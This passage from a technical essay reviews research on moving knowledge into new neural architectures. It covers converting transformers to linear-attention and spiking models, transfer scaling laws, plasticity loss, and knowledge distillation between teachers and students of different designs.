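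In the second stage, they moved the result into a modified Mamba block. They set $B_t = \phi(k_t)$, $C_t = \phi(q_t)$ and $x_t = v_t$, adding a value projection that ordinary Mamba doesn't have. Mamba has three parts with no counterpart in the old network: the decay factor, a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and a gate that scales the output. The researchers set all three to have no effect at first, much as OpenAI's surgery multiplied new units by zero. Mamba stores the rate of decay as a logarithm, so a rate of zero would require a logarithm of minus infinity, where training cannot change anything because gradients vanish. They solved this with an extra multiplier that starts at zero and can grow.

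At the start of the second stage, the new network therefore computed exactly what the linear-attention network had. The researchers then trained all of the new network except the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back, on ordinary next-token prediction for another 9 billion tokens.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

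| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, the teacher | 13.86 |
| Direct distillation into Mamba | Over 100 |
| First stage only | 25.71 |
| Second stage only | 15.74 |
| Linear attention, without the Mamba parts | 14.89 |
| Both stages, half the tokens each | 14.47 |
| Both stages, 10% and 90% of the tokens | 14.01 |

The conversion used 10 billion tokens, 3.3% of the 300 billion Pythia had originally trained on, and took under 33 hours on eight A100 GPUs. These corrected results come from a new run of every experiment, after an error in the paper's first version kept the decay factors from training properly.

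The perplexities make the student look slightly better than it is. Moudgil and colleagues tested both models on a sample of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they had used to train the student, while Pythia was trained on a broader mixture. In a smaller experiment with a 160-million-parameter Pythia, the student's perplexity was 24.18 and the teacher's was 39.38. The student can hardly be that much better at language than the model it came from, and it did worse on seven of the ten standard tests in the same experiment.

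At the billion-parameter scale, the student averaged 42.6% on those ten tests and the teacher 45.3%. By far the largest loss was on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, where the student scored 32.7% and the teacher 42.1%. In about 80% of these passages the missing word has already appeared, so a model with exact recall has a large advantage. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the gap to linear attention, because networks that use it generally have trouble with recall. If they are right, much of the student's loss comes from a weakness that its new architecture has regardless of how it gets its weights.

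### Why direct conversion fails

The same table helps explain why direct distillation produced a perplexity of over 100. With the second stage alone, the student reached 15.74, even though nobody had trained $\phi$ to imitate softmax attention. That student already had the adapted Mamba block, which had a place for each of the old weights and new parts that initially had no effect. Most of the improvement over direct distillation therefore seems to come from designing the new network to fit the old weights. Matching the layers first, in stage one, lowered the perplexity further to 14.01. This split between the two sources of improvement is approximate because the paper gives few details of the direct distillation.

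*Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design. Copying the attention weights doesn't determine how fast the memory should fade, how strongly each token should be written into it, or how much of it the layer should output. Arbitrary settings make the network behave badly at first, and much of the training then goes into repairing it. Zhou and colleagues instead choose the settings using statistics of the teacher's attention.

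A converted model can at first lose almost all of its ability to predict text. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that their converted model's loss began above 10, compared with about 11.9 for a model that guesses evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Yet 3 billion tokens of distillation were enough to restore its general language ability. The weights still held the knowledge, but the layers around them could not use it at first.

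The first conversions, from 2021 on, just continued ordinary training after the switch. Several methods from 2024 added distillation, including Hedgehog, MOHAWK and LoLCATs. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the method that is now usual, which matches each new layer to the one it replaces and then trains the whole student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Many researchers also keep some of the old attention. The same paper converts 75% of the attention layers in two models and leaves the others unchanged. Pan and colleagues say that such hybrids recover much faster than networks that use only linear attention, and that several companies have used conversions of this type in large commercial models.

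### SpikingBrain

*SpikingBrain*, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the conversion that sounds closest to brain-like AGI. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) made two models from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight transformer with 7 billion parameters.

SpikingBrain-7B alternates layers of linear attention with layers of sliding-window attention, which is softmax attention restricted to roughly the most recent 4,000 tokens. The researchers reused all the original model's attention and feed-forward weights. They argue that this works because both replacements approximate the original attention pattern, sliding-window attention by dropping the distant entries and linear attention by simplifying the whole pattern. They added few new parameters because a short training run with a low learning rate cannot train many random weights well.

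SpikingBrain-76B is a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks, or "experts". The researchers made the experts by copying Qwen's feed-forward weights many times, and the copies diverged during training. The model uses about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters per token and keeps full softmax attention in four layers.

Converting the smaller model took about 150 billion tokens. Pan and colleagues put this at 2% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the conversion used about 0.8% as much data as the original training. The next table gives the scores in percent, with Qwen2.5-7B's scores under the same test conditions in brackets.

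| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 65.8 (74.2) | 73.6 (75.3) |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 71.6 (81.7) | 78.8 (81.5) |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 69.8 (81.6) | 78.9 (81.7) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 43.3 (44.0) | 42.0 (43.6) |
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 70.9 (72.8) | 73.3 (73.4) |

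Pan and colleagues say the smaller model recovers nearly 90% of its base model's performance. That somewhat overstates how well it does on the exams, where guessing among four options already gives 25%. On MMLU, Qwen scored 49 points above guessing and SpikingBrain-7B scored 41, so SpikingBrain-7B kept about 83% of Qwen's margin. The losses are much larger on exams than on questions about science and everyday scenes. The 76B model comes closer to its 7-billion-parameter base on the exams but still doesn't overtake it, despite having ten times as many parameters.

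None of these scores come from a spiking network. Pan and colleagues added the spikes afterwards. Biological neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, while the parts of a transformer exchange continuous numbers, called activations. SpikingBrain turns each activation $x$ into a whole number of spikes:

$$s = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{V}\right), \qquad V = \frac{\text{mean}(|x|)}{k}$$

$V$ is a firing threshold that rises when overall activity is high, and $k$ is a setting that controls the number of spikes. The network can then spread the count over several time steps as binary digits. A count of 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes a spike, a pause and a spike. The average activation in SpikingBrain-7B produced 1.13 spikes, and 18.4% of the channels produced none. The conversion to spikes required 128 samples of text and about an hour and a half on one GPU. Together with a coarser storage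 format for the weights, it lowered the 7B model's average score on seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8%, and the 76B model's from 73.0% to 71.3%.

On a chip that computes only when a spike arrives, the silent channels would use almost no energy. The researchers estimate that each multiplication would take 97.7% less energy than in 16-bit arithmetic, though they say the figure assumes ideal hardware. An ordinary GPU handles the spike counts as plain integers and gets no such benefit.

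SpikingBrain resembles the brain mainly in how its parts signal to each other. Pan and colleagues also compare linear attention to human memory, which is also compressed and constantly updated, and the experts to specialised brain regions, but these analogies are loose. No part of the model learns the way the brain is thought to learn. Pan and colleagues also left out the gradual leak of charge that standard models of a neuron include, because it makes large networks hard to train.

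### Cheaper conversions, and what they can lose

SpikingBrain2.0, the successor, needed far less data. Converting it from Qwen3-4B took 14 billion tokens before the final instruction training, and about 4,656 A100 GPU-hours in total. The new model kept more than 95% of its base model's average score.

Part of the improvement came from choosing which layers to convert. Pan and colleagues replaced the attention in each of the 36 layers, one at a time, and measured how much the model's scores fell. Early layers were the most sensitive, probably because everything after them depends on their output. The final design uses linear attention in 26 layers, a sparse form of softmax attention in nine others, most of them early, and full attention in the last layer. In a short comparison, a model with this selection scored 60.3% on MMLU, against 55.2% for one that spaced the softmax layers evenly. The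 researchers also left out the short convolution that Mamba-style networks normally have, because it would have taken the design further from the original transformer.

In all these cases, reusing the weights saves training only if the new architecture stays close to the old one. Someone who wanted to put a transformer's weights into a truly brain-like network could not choose the architecture for its similarity to a transformer, and would have to expect to do more training.

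A conversion can also remove behaviour that test scores don't capture. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that a model may lose some of its instruction-following and alignment behaviour because the text used for conversion resembles pretraining data. The paper calls this a shortcoming of all existing methods for distilling transformers into hybrids. Developers train safe behaviour into a model late, with comparatively little data, so a conversion may preserve the model's knowledge better than its safe behaviour. Anyone who converts an open-weight model would have to recheck its safety training and possibly redo it.

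### How much data do inherited weights replace?

Conversion costs tell only half the story, since the purpose of inheriting weights is to learn something new with less data. The best-known measurement of that saving leaves the architecture alone and changes the subject matter. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on 24 billion characters of English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it follows a simple law:

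$$D_T = k \cdot D_F^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

$D_T$ is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. $D_F$ is the amount of Python the pretrained model actually trained on, also in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The exponent $\alpha$ is smaller when the two kinds of data are closer. The exponent $\beta$ gives the benefit of a larger model, and $k$ is a constant. For English to Python, the fitted values are $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

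Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is about as much text as a short book:

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \times (3 \times 10^5)^{0.18} \times (4 \times 10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.9 \times 10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

According to the law, pretraining on English was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times as much Python as the model trained on. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of roughly 1,000 off their graph for the same run, so the law can be off by a factor of two in an individual case.

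With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ grows by only about half, and the factor falls from 475 to around 72. With ten times as many parameters, $D_T$ grows 2.4-fold. Inherited weights therefore help most when the model is large and there is very little new data. They also help more when the pretraining data is closer to the new task. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constants changed to $k = 2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, which raises $D_T$ in the same example to about 550 million characters.

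The law would probably look different for a brain-like algorithm, because it measures the benefit of inherited weights by how much data a transformer trained by gradient descent would have needed without them. If a new algorithm could learn Python from a few million characters without help, inherited weights could not save it 140 million characters. In the Atari experiments, agents that learned faster on their own likewise had less to gain from a teacher.

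The evidence also covers only one pair of subjects, and only cases where new data is scarce. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes a transfer gap, a limit on how much pretraining can help with a given task even with unlimited pretraining data, so some of the knowledge has to come from the task itself.

### When inherited weights hurt

Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining sometimes hurt performance. Their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size can use well. The researchers called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed less able to adapt to new data. They had not tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, so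 better settings might have helped, and they thought large models might behave differently.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, had already found a related problem with image classifiers. When a new batch of data arrives, a developer can retrain the network from scratch on everything collected so far, or try to save computation by continuing from the current weights, which is called a warm start. The warm-started networks did significantly worse on new images than those trained from scratch, although both had seen the same data by the end.

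Their remedy is called shrink and perturb. Before each round of training, it replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\lambda\theta + \gamma\theta_{\text{init}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is a fresh set of random weights and both multipliers are below 1. The result lies between a warm start and a fresh one. Shrinking the weights largely preserves what the network computes, and the noise makes it easier to train. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) settled on $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ in its own experiments, so the network kept less than half the size of each old weight. In other words, developers may get more out of inherited weights if they deliberately weaken them.

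Loss of plasticity is the more general name for a network's declining ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated it with a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks, and published a fuller account in 2024. Standard training methods gradually got worse at learning each new task. The researchers largely solved this with continual backpropagation, which combines gradient descent with a steady replacement of little-used units by fresh random ones. (Forgetting is a separate problem. A network can remember its old tasks perfectly well and still be slow to learn new ones.)

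These early results came from small networks. Research since 2025 has found similar effects in language models:

- *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models with a billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if their pretraining had gone on too long, beyond roughly 2 trillion tokens. The paper's theory predicts the most damage when the new task differs greatly from the old one.
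- *EvoLM* (2025) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. Pretraining beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter brought little further benefit to later training, and on some tasks the results got worse.
- Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs in which a model first trained on one body of data and then continued on another, or continued after they had enlarged it.

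Liew and Kato's results fit the formula

$$L = A\, D_1^{-\alpha_1}\, D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E$$

where $L$ is the final loss, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other symbols are positive constants. More training in the first stage lowers the loss at the start of the second, through $D_1^{-\alpha_1}$. It also brings the exponent on $D_2$ closer to zero, which makes each further token less useful. Weights from a long training run thus give a better start and slower progress.

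The effect was strongest when the architecture changed. Liew and Kato doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by stacking copies of its layers, and compared it with a billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, even though the comparison did not count the first model's training. In Dota 2, OpenAI's agent Rerun, also trained from scratch, overtook its much-altered predecessor. The formula also predicts that, with enough second-stage data, a base model with less training would end up ahead of one with more. The differences became too small to separate from noise, so that prediction remains unconfirmed.

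Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, asked whether larger models avoid the problem. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they took a copy of the model and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. At first, more training usually helped. Later, every model got slower at learning Vietnamese, the smallest ones almost immediately. The turning point followed another power law:

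$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

$T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For a billion parameters, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, close to the 2 trillion at which billion-parameter models had become harder to fine-tune. For 7 billion parameters, it gives about 9 trillion tokens. Since the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size less than doubles the number of tokens before the decline begins. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so abrupt switches between languages cannot be the only cause. In some networks, most of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but neither this nor any other measurement consistently tracked the decline.

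These findings are only limited evidence against borrowing weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with itself after one cycle, not with a randomly initialized network, so a model that has lost some plasticity by this measure may still learn Vietnamese much faster than one that starts from nothing. The changes were also small, and the largest model's early improvement was little more than 1.5%. Qwen2.5-7B had trained on 18 trillion tokens, twice the number at which the formula predicts trouble for a network of its size, yet its conversion into SpikingBrain-7B worked. However, applying the formula to Qwen2.5-7B is a long extrapolation from 314 million parameters, and SpikingBrain continued to predict the same general kind of text, which is the easiest case.

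Most of the harm from inherited weights appears when there is plenty of new data, the model is small for the amount it has to learn, or the new task is far from the old one. An algorithm built to learn from little data would start in the conditions where inherited weights help most. But as it kept learning, it would collect more data of its own, and the same weights might then hold it back. Its designers would need something like shrink and perturb or continual backpropagation, or an algorithm that doesn't lose plasticity in the first place. They might also use a checkpoint saved partway through training instead of the finished model.

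### The learning rule stays the same

The main limit of all these conversions is that they change the network but keep its learning rule. Moudgil and colleagues' student trains by gradient descent to predict the next token, as Pythia did, and it shares Pythia's tokens, embeddings and feed-forward design. SpikingBrain also learns by gradient descent on text. Rounding to a whole number of spikes has no useful gradient, so when Pan and colleagues train with spikes, they calculate the gradients as if there were no rounding. The experiments therefore show that knowledge can pass between architectures that share a learning rule, but not that it can pass to a different learning rule.

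A new learning rule could use old weights only if its network can compute roughly what the old one computed, and if the rule can then improve that network without ruining it. The conversions are encouraging on the first condition, at least for related designs, and a developer could use gradient descent for the conversion and switch to the new rule afterwards. There is almost no evidence on the second condition. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error, and it can leave knowledge spread across them in a form that only makes sense as a whole. A rule that changes each connection using only local signals, as many neuroscientists think the brain does, might not be able to build on that. AlphaStar's history is a mild warning, because it kept both its architecture and gradient descent and still gained far more from practice when a penalty kept it close to the human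 play it had first learned.

To test whether a trained model's weights help the new rule learn, researchers could convert the model into a network that suits the rule and make a second copy with random weights. They would then train both with that rule and compare how much data each needs to reach the same skill. None of the conversion papers includes this test. Even if the weights didn't help, the new learner could still learn from the old model's outputs.

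## Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation requires much less similarity between two systems than copying weights does, because the student needs only the teacher's outputs.

### What a teacher adds to the text

In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one correct answer at each position, the token that actually came next. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The student's loss at each position is

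$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log q(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

where $x$ is the token that came next, $p(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$, and $q(a)$ is the student's. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and with $\lambda = 1$ the student learns only from the teacher. (Some versions first divide both networks' raw scores by a "temperature" above 1, which makes the small probabilities count for more.)

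Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a", the vocabulary has four words, and the student is untrained. In this copy of the sentence, the next word is "mug". A gradient step changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the word's target probability minus the student's probability for it.

| Word | Student | Teacher | Change when learning from the text | Change when learning from the teacher |
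| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| pot | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| piano | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The loss is 1.39 in both cases, but the training steps are very different. Training on the text alone lowers the probabilities of "cup" and "piano" by the same amount, although "cup" is the most likely word. Ordinary training corrects this over many similar sentences. Estimating the 60% for "cup" with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes $0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.05^2$, or 96 sentences. A good teacher can provide the estimate in one sentence because it has already learned from many similar ones, but a student learns a bad teacher's mistakes just as efficiently.

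Researchers call the information in the teacher's smaller probabilities dark knowledge. A rival explanation for why soft targets help is that they only keep the student from becoming overconfident, as label smoothing does. If so, any soft target would work. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher trained on the whole collection, and the students trained on part of it, using the correct labels, labels softened evenly across the other categories, or the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

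| Share of the photographs | Correct labels | Evenly softened labels | Teacher's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12.4 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 35.7 | 60.8 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 53.7 | 69.9 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

Even softening added about half a point at every size. The teacher added 25 points when the student had a tenth of the photographs, and only 2 when it had them all. With a teacher and 40% of the photographs, a student did as well as one with all of them and no teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues estimate that a teacher generally cuts the data a student needs by about a factor of three, and interpolating between the rows of the table gives similar figures. This saving applies only to the student, because the teacher had already been trained on the missing photographs.

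In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) also reject label smoothing, this time for language models. They compared distilled students with an undistilled one on about 500,000 tokens. On roughly 68% of these, both the teacher and the undistilled student had the right token among their ten best guesses, and distillation changed almost nothing. On another 2–5%, only the teacher did, and distillation improved the student's perplexity by 30–40%. On 2–4%, only the undistilled student did, and distillation made perplexity 55–65% worse. That harm is a good reason to keep some of the ordinary loss in the mixture.

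### How much a teacher saves

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used pure distillation, with $\lambda = 1$, and fitted the student's final loss with

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

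$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$.

The last bracket has the same form as the Chinchilla law, so a bigger student with more data gets closer to its teacher. The factors before it explain what researchers call the capacity gap. When the teacher is much better than the student could become by itself, the middle factor is close to 1, and $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves. The distance between teacher and student then widens, and eventually it widens faster than the teacher improves. Beyond that point, a better teacher produces a worse student. (Taken literally, the formula never lets a student beat its teacher, because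 the second term is positive. Busbridge and colleagues did observe some students that beat theirs.)

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on who pays for the teacher. With the usual estimates, the total cost in FLOP is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher on $D_T$ tokens. For a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, the three terms are $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ and $7.7 \times 10^{21}$. Just running the teacher costs more than twice as much as training the student, though a developer can store the probabilities and reuse them for other students.

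Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, because ordinary training always produced a better student when the computing budget included the teacher's training. Second, the student's data or computation must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up even without counting the teacher's training, because only the student's own capacity limits what it can learn from text, while an imperfectly chosen teacher limits it further.

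Someone with a new learning algorithm would easily meet the first condition. The second also seems likely to hold for an algorithm that learns from little data. Running a teacher with a trillion parameters over 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood, would take $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is about 3% of the compute OpenAI used to update the weights of its Dota 2 agent Rerun. But the thresholds come from experiments on transformers, and a faster learner would probably gain less from a teacher, as in the Atari experiments.

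Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, pairing it with each of 24 teachers. For each teacher, they tried six mixtures, set by $\lambda$, and kept the best one. The table shows the average change in the student's scores on 15 tests, as a percentage of the score without a teacher.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
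| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 30 billion | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| 50 billion | +0.7 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| 80 billion | +0.9 | +1.8 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| 100 billion | +0.7 | +1.9 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| 300 billion | +1.5 | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.8 |

Most teachers helped, including some that were smaller than the student and had trained on less text. Weak teachers were useful only with a low $\lambda$, usually 0.2. With pure distillation, the weakest one made the student's perplexity 69% worse. The 8-billion-parameter teacher seemed to become less useful with more training.

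These percentages are small, and some of the pattern may be chance. Lu and Liu trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model twice on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds, and its average scores were 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. Choosing the best of six mixtures also inflates the weaker teachers' results. Perplexity on text from outside the training collection is a steadier measure, and the student's gain on it also fell, from 8.9% to 7.2%, when the largest teacher trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

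Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much text a teacher replaces. On held-out text from the training collection, the best teacher lowered the perplexity of a student trained on 50 billion tokens by 4.3%, from 12.17 to about 11.65. Without a teacher, a model of the same size needed nearly 80 billion tokens to reach that perplexity, or about one and a half times as much text. This is well below the threefold saving on photographs, probably because 50 billion tokens is already a fair amount of data for a model of this size.

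Distillation that saves data doesn't always save computation. When Lanzillotta and colleagues trained small language models on books, distillation from two of the three teachers took more FLOP than ordinary training to reach the same result.

Their experiments with little data also allow a comparison between borrowing through outputs and borrowing through weights. The teachers were image classifiers pretrained on a much larger collection, and the researchers retrained only the last layer on each new set of photographs. The students learned from the same photographs but started without the pretrained weights.

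| Set (number of photographs) | Inherited weights, new last layer | Student, teacher's probabilities | Student, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers (1,020) | 86.6 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
| Textures (1,880) | 67.4 | 37.0 | 28.4 |
| Aircraft (6,667) | 45.2 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Caltech objects (7,810) | 94.0 | 74.0 | 71.6 |
| Cars (8,144) | 55.0 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Food (75,750) | 70.8 | 75.1 | 81.8 |

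On flowers, the inherited weights added about 51 points, while the teacher's outputs added fewer than 6. A thousand photographs were too few for the outputs to convey much of what the teacher had learned. On aircraft and cars, where the inherited weights fitted the task poorly, students outperformed the teacher but still gained from its outputs. On food, the largest set, learning from the teacher's outputs made the students worse.

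A developer could avoid the shortage of inputs by running the teacher on as many photographs or pages as the student can use. But if the new algorithm's appeal is that it learns from few examples, the choice of examples matters, because the teacher can pass on only what is relevant to them.

A developer can always get full probabilities from an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model does not have to provide them. The student can instead train on text that the teacher generates, a method also called distillation, which has led to disputes between companies. In the tea example, the student would then get single words drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, and would again need about 96 of them to estimate how often "cup" comes next. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to this kind of distillation, but did not test this.

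### Teachers and students of different designs

In most of these experiments, the student was the same kind of network as its teacher. A brain-like system would be a different kind of system from its teacher, and it might not even divide its inputs and outputs the same way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning the TIDE*, had to deal with that last problem in diffusion language models, which start from a passage with its words hidden and fill them in over several steps, often many at a time. The student had 0.6 billion parameters. One teacher had 8 billion and used the same vocabulary as the student. The other had 16 billion and split text into different tokens, so its probabilities could not be matched to the student's token by token.

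To train a student whose vocabulary differs from the teacher's, Zhang and colleagues find the shortest stretches of text that contain whole tokens in both vocabularies, and compare the probability each model gives to a stretch. The usual loss is unstable here because its gradient contains the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a stretch a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900, and a badly aligned stretch can easily produce such a disagreement. Swapping the two models' roles in the loss replaces the ratio with $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. It also ignores stretches to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.5, because the logarithm is then zero.

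Distillation raised the student's average on eight tests modestly, from 32.7 without a teacher to 34.2 with the best method, which used the teacher with the different vocabulary. Simply matching the other teacher's token probabilities lowered the average to 30.6. The student was converted from Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary left-to-right model that averages 40.9 on the same tests, so distillation recovered less than a fifth of the drop. The paper highlights the student's score of 48.8 on a programming test, compared with 32.3 for the left-to-right model, but the student scored 46.3 without a teacher. Both teachers were diffusion models like the student, so the experiment can't show how well knowledge passes from a left-to-right model to a diffusion model.

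Robots have a simpler common language, since two controllers for the same arm must output the same kind of movements. In Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, a team at the University of Hong Kong, the student learns only from the teacher's actions and never from its internal states. The teacher is a large model pretrained on many robots' recorded movements, and the student has no such pretraining. Training goes as follows:

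1. The student learns from 100 to 200 human demonstrations of a task, such as folding a dishcloth.
2. It attempts the task while a separate model estimates its progress from camera images.
3. If progress stops for too long, the teacher takes over and tries to finish. The system discards the attempt if the teacher fails as well.
4. The student trains on the human demonstrations, on the teacher's advice for the situations it got itself into, and on the teacher's recoveries.

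From 12 prepared mistakes, the student recovered 8 times and the teacher 9. A student that had learned only from human demonstrations recovered 4 times. Students that also had the teacher's advice but never saw the teacher take over recovered 5 times. Twelve trials are few, but the order makes sense because advice about a single mistake doesn't show the situations that follow the correction, which may need further corrections.

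Those students had the same architecture as the teacher, which isolates the effect of the training method. Lu and colleagues report that transfer was also effective for two students with other architectures. This kind of training would suit a new algorithm because the teacher responds to the student's own mistakes, as with QDagger on Atari.

*SilverSpoon-KD* (Davey and Broman, 2026) is the clearest warning that distillation may work poorly when the teacher and student have different designs. Davey and Broman built software for several kinds of distillation and tried it on eight pairs of models. In one pair, the teacher was GPT-2 and the student was a small network modelled on DeepSeek-V3, which uses a different form of attention and encodes word order differently. Training each block of the student to reproduce the corresponding block of the teacher wasn't feasible, because the student's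 blocks could not use the teacher's internal signals. Davey and Broman could still train the student to match the teacher's outputs, but it remained notably worse than the teacher. They take this as a practical limit on how different the two models can be.

That conclusion rests on one run with one pair of very small models, and architecture may not be the only reason for the gap. Matching blocks alone also failed when Davey and Broman shrank GPT-2 but kept its basic design, giving a perplexity of 245,281. It worked when they replaced only the attention inside each layer and kept everything around it. For two image classifiers of different designs, matching the final outputs worked better than matching how the teacher related one image to another. Internal signals seem to transfer only when the student has corresponding parts, as in the conversions that reuse weights, whereas matching final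 outputs requires less structural similarity.

The loss also doesn't require the student to copy anyone. A learner that works by prediction, as Byrnes thinks the brain does, could in principle use a teacher's probabilities to improve its predictions about text. But its learning rule would normally get a single event as a target, and might not be able to use a list of probabilities instead.

### Can a student learn how to learn?

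Byrnes argues that imitation cannot pass on the ability to keep learning, by which he means more than storing new facts. His examples are AlphaZero after a million games against itself and a person after twenty years in a new career. In both, a learning rule has repeatedly changed the system's weights, giving it new concepts on which it can build others.

Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict every move of a DQN agent while the agent teaches itself the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. If the transformer's weights were then frozen and it played on its own, Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another 10 million moves until it played far better than anything it had observed. DQN improves by changing its weights, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations. An imitator with unlimited computation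 could search through all possible programs and find DQN's learning algorithm. In practice, Byrnes says, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few steps of learning, and the commenters under his post mostly dispute how far this goes. Each learning step builds on the one before, but a transformer can perform only as many steps in sequence as it has layers before it must output a token. One reader replied that the model can remove this limit by writing down its conclusions and reading them back. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems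 that go beyond the books, however many notes it made, because the notes would be as unintelligible as the books to a model whose weights had not changed. The reader thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes suited to its own early layers. Nobody had run the experiment when they discussed it.

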